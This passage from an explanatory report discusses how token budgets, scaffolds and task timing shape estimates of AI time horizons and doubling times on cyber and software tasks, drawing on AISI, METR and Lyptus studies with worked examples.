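5. **Count refusals separately.** Testers should publish the number of refusals beside the score and, where they can get permission, rerun those attempts with the filters off. If they can't, the score with refusals as failures is a lower bound on what the model could have solved in that setup, and the score without the refused attempts is only a rough guide to how much higher it might be.

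## Choosing the token budget and drawing the trend line

After choosing an agent and checking its flags, testers still have to set its token budget. A larger budget raises scores, and it can also make the trend steeper because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI examined both effects in studies published in March, May and July 2026.

### Attempts of up to 50 million tokens

Limits on tokens, turns, time or money keep tests affordable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, these limits used to have little effect on results because many models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget. For the March study, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

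Such a long attempt can exceed a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI therefore used a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier history so the model can continue.

Older and newer models both solved more tasks with the larger token budgets, but the newer ones, from November 2025, gained more. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

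Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take about another 50 million tokens per attempt.

The average attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model.

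Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high for very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. In AISI's example, short attempts would use 40 million tokens per success and long ones up to 167 million. But short attempts might never solve the hardest tasks, so testers should look separately for the budget with the lowest cost per success on hard tasks.

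AISI and Irregular could not quantify how much of the gain came from the scaffold's design and how much from the model. Compaction is part of the scaffold, and without it a model would run out of context or lose its early history. But some models gained much more than others from the same type of scaffold, so AISI concludes that the ability to use a large token budget depends on the model. In terms of the two-by-two comparison, this is an interaction between model and setup.

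### How testers fit a time horizon

AISI's next two studies track progress with time horizons instead of solve rates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure, and the nonprofit METR publishes the best-known series, mostly for software tasks.

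Testers first time skilled people on each task, or estimate how long they would need. Then they run the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times, with every attempt scored as a pass or a fail. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the testers fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

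P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Setting P to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

which is 15 minutes in this example. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so the two shouldn't be joined in one trend.

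To get a trend line, testers plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against release date and fit a straight line. If the horizon rises from 15 minutes to two hours in a year, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors that are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones do change the doubling time.

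### Doubling times with a 2.5-million-token cap

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These rates multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and 5.9 a year, respectively.

AISI's May study, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months for the same period.

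AISI's February estimate allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task in a simple scaffold. With those limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the best models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. It kept the lower limit to keep old and new results comparable, and because without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

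The second reason is that a tight cap changes what the test measures. It keeps an easy task set difficult by limiting tokens, so a model can score higher than its predecessor by using fewer tokens on tasks that the predecessor could also have solved with a larger budget. This does seem to happen. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's budget work, reports that newer models needed fewer output tokens on the CTF tasks they could solve.

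Even with the cap, the latest models nearly exhausted the task set. Six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap. The results therefore don't show how long a task would have to be before these models started to fail. Both models were far above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

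Six long tasks is a very small sample, and AISI has timed people on only some of them. Estimates of human time can also change a lot. AISI's estimate for The Last Ones, its simulated company network, was 14 hours in one paper and roughly 20 hours in the July study. Harder ranges such as Zero Energy leave more room to measure improvement in stronger models, but AISI doesn't calculate horizons from its ranges because it has so few.

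### The trend at 50 million tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the July study, recalculated the horizons at several token budgets. If an agent found a flag after 8 million tokens, for example, the attempt counts as a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 50 million. Kassianik and colleagues consider this the most credible way to compare budgets, because both scores come from the same completed run and so can't differ by luck. The method can't show whether an agent would have worked differently if it had known its budget was small.

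For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper slope would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, raising annual growth from about 6-fold to about 17-fold. This conversion is only illustrative, because AISI estimated the 4.7 months over a longer period.

At the frontier, the larger token budget raised the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

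AISI explains that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task, so a 2.5-million-token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The cap has little effect on an older model's score, because the model would fail most of those tasks anyway, but it takes more away from a newer model that could have finished them. The cap therefore lowers the recent end of the trend line.

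The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain. The longest task in the set took 12 hours in May, so 14 hours is beyond the range AISI tested unless it has since added longer ones. The July study also used a penalised fit, which stops the curve from becoming extreme when a model solves almost every task, so estimates near the top of the range depend partly on the strength of the penalty. The evidence that the trend gets steeper is stronger than the evidence for the exact 60% figure.

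McFadyen and colleagues report that ten models, from o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), attempted 71 tasks five times each in the CTF tests. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even these scores are lower bounds.

The researchers divided the gains from one generation to the next into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs.
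- **Reliability** is how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is how many output tokens those solutions take.

Newer models improved in reach, reliability and token efficiency on the CTF tasks, and the gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks. The capped trend therefore reflects more than models using fewer tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

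Larger budgets also don't help on every task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual limit of 16 million tokens and gained only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

### Lyptus Research's estimate at 2 million tokens

Lyptus Research, which grew out of Peters's work on cyber horizons, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and help from ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both reached a horizon of about three hours.

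Different tasks, models and starting dates are more likely to explain the gap between the 5.7-month and 4.7-month estimates than token budgets or success thresholds. The budgets are similar. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the doubling time if b is the same for every model, because the 80% horizon is then a constant fraction of the 50% horizon. AISI's eight-month estimate was the same at both thresholds.

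Lyptus also found that its token budget was too small for the newest models. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of 10 million tokens. Lyptus concludes that it is probably still underestimating the rate of progress. That would follow if older models gained less from the same budget increase, as they did in AISI's tests, but one model's gain isn't enough to establish it.

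The 10.5 hours may also be partly due to luck. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary, describes the larger-budget run as a repeat of the tasks that the model had failed. If the earlier successes were kept, a task with a 40% chance of success per attempt would have a 64% chance over the two rounds, even if the extra tokens made no difference.

Combining estimates made with different methods can badly distort a trend. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. Lyptus's horizon was three hours, for models released about eight months later. A trend line drawn from Peters's horizon to Lyptus's would give a doubling time of only 1.6 months.

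Much of that jump came from the change of method. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters notes that each model made only one attempt per task. Peters also acknowledges that the human times, many of them based on the fastest competition teams, may have made the horizons much too low. If so, the doubling time could still be about right even though the six-minute figure is too low.

### Why the result counts against pure catching-up

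When AISI gave every model the same budget of 50 million tokens, the older models gained something, but the newer ones gained more and the gap widened. This is evidence against the catching-up explanation, which holds that older models already had the ability and restrictive tests hid it. If that were right, the generous budget should have helped the older models most and made the trend flatter.

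The capped trend is also evidence against pure catching-up. Every model on it has the same token limit, so the rise can't come from testers allowing later models more tokens.

But neither result covers the earliest CTF scores. The ten models in the CTF tests date from April 2025 or later, while the original InterCode-CTF loop limited the score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. AISI did test GPT-4o on its ranges, and the model remained far behind Opus 4.6 on a long attack when both had 10 million tokens. On the 32-step company network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

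A defender of the catching-up explanation could reply that AISI's scaffold suits newer models better. For example, an older model might write poor summaries of its own work and do better in a scaffold that stored its notes differently. McFadyen and colleagues list using a single scaffold as a limitation. To settle this, someone would have to put serious effort into a long-running scaffold for an older model.

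How the token budget is divided also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. They didn't run this comparison on the CTF tasks, but on all five of their non-cyber benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the split than older ones. The pattern is rough, since it comes from only six models, but it suggests that extra attempts can flatten a trend while longer attempts make it steeper.

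Weak early tests make a trend too steep, but a small fixed token budget lowers its latest points and makes progress look too slow.

### Whether vendor scaffolds would change METR's trend

Developers put far more work into their own coding agents than most testers put into a scaffold, so a trend based on simple scaffolds might understate every model's capabilities. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this possibility on software tasks.

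METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, where the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best. METR then recalculated the time horizons from random resamples of its results. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce, and Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%.

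A lack of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result for Claude Code. When METR raised the agent's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the horizon barely changed.

METR suggests that these products do less well when running alone because their developers built them for users who check in often. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR could also have missed a moderate difference because its estimates are imprecise. The result may not carry over to hacking, since GPT-5 solved 13 more XBOW challenges in Codex than in OpenCode.

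METR's trend line doesn't hold the scaffold strictly fixed, either. METR used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and its preliminary tests suggest that each model does better in the scaffold it was given.

### Three lines from the same two models

Testers can draw a trend line by holding the setup fixed, using the best setup available at each date, or re-running old models in today's setup. An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the three lines can be. Suppose an old model came out in January 2024 and a new one in January 2026, and testers have measured each model's 50% horizon twice, once in the best setup from each date.

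| Invented horizons | Setup of January 2024 | Setup of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| New model | 32 minutes | 256 minutes |

| Line | Points joined | Doubling time | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setup | 2 and 32 minutes | 6 months | How much better do newer models do under unchanged conditions? |
| Best effort at each date | 2 and 256 minutes | 3.4 months | What could people get from AI at the time? |
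| Old model re-run today | 8 and 256 minutes | 4.8 months | How much have models improved if all of them get today's methods? |

These doubling times are all correct. The best-effort line contains seven doublings. Four come from changing the model in the old setup and two from changing the setup for the old model. The seventh comes from the interaction between model and setup, since the new setup multiplies the old model's horizon by four and the new model's by eight.

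If the old model had instead gone from 2 minutes to 64 in the new setup, the re-run line would have a doubling time of 12 months. Much of the apparent progress would then have come from better testing. If the old model had reached 256 minutes, the re-run line would be flat and the catching-up explanation would be completely right.

AISI's 2.5-million-token trend uses the same setup for every model. Such a trend is easy to extend, but it becomes misleading once the setup holds some models back more than others. In the forecast that Pimpale and colleagues based on the best public results, the setup can vary, so the slope reflects both better models and better testing.

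The re-run line is the most useful for judging how much of a past rise came from the models. AISI's 50-million-token trend is close to a re-run line for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend comparing model generations with the same protocol and at matched budgets, over a wide shared range. The re-run line can still favor today's models if today's setup suits them best. Testing old and new models with both old and new setups would reveal this.

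### Models that are no longer available

A re-run line requires access to the old models, and companies withdraw them. When METR moved to a larger task set and new testing software, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but with the old software.

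METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

Testers can also link two setups by running the same models in both. METR did this for its old and new software, using five models and the original tasks.

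| Model | Horizon with old software | Horizon with new software | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.93 |

The geometric mean of the five ratios is 0.94, so on average the change of software made little difference. A tester could multiply a withdrawn model's old horizon by 0.94 to estimate what it would have reached in the new setup. If GPT-4o had been the only model tested in both setups, the factor would have been 0.65. Some of the variation between the ratios is noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, which suggests that they were sensitive to the scaffold.

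Linking assumes that the new setup would have helped or hurt an untested model about as much as it did the models tested in both setups. InterCode-CTF shows how this can fail. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in the original loop and 71 with ReAct, a gain of 2.44 in log-odds. GPT-4 solved 40 in the original loop, and nobody has published its score with ReAct. Adding GPT-4o's gain would put GPT-4 at about 77, ahead of GPT-4o. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because GPT-4o had trouble with the original loop's format and GPT-4 probably had less.

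Using several linking models, including some close in age and design to the missing one, and reporting the range of their estimates is safer. Testers can also run new models in the old setup if they kept it. METR did this with its tasks in 2025, running o3 and o4-mini on both the original task set and the updated one so that it could add them to the existing trend line, according to a staff member's comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. Running new models in the old setup extends a fixed-setup line, but it can't show what an old model would have done with better tools. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone with a copy can test them again.
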